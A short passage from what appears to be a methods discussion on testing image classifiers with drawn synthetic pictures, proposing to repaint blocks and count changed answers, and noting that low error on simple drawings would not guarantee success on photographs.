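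The coloured shapes of Tang and colleagues already come close to this design. Instead of inspecting attacked pictures by eye, as they did, one could repaint the blocks in every test picture and count how often the classifier's answer changes. The two-feature example of Korshunova and colleagues would fit the design if the program drew the features first and then computed the label from the sign of the first feature.

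Drawn pictures are much simpler than photographs, so a low error on them would not guarantee success on real images. A high error would be harder to dismiss, because the method would have failed on an easier problem.
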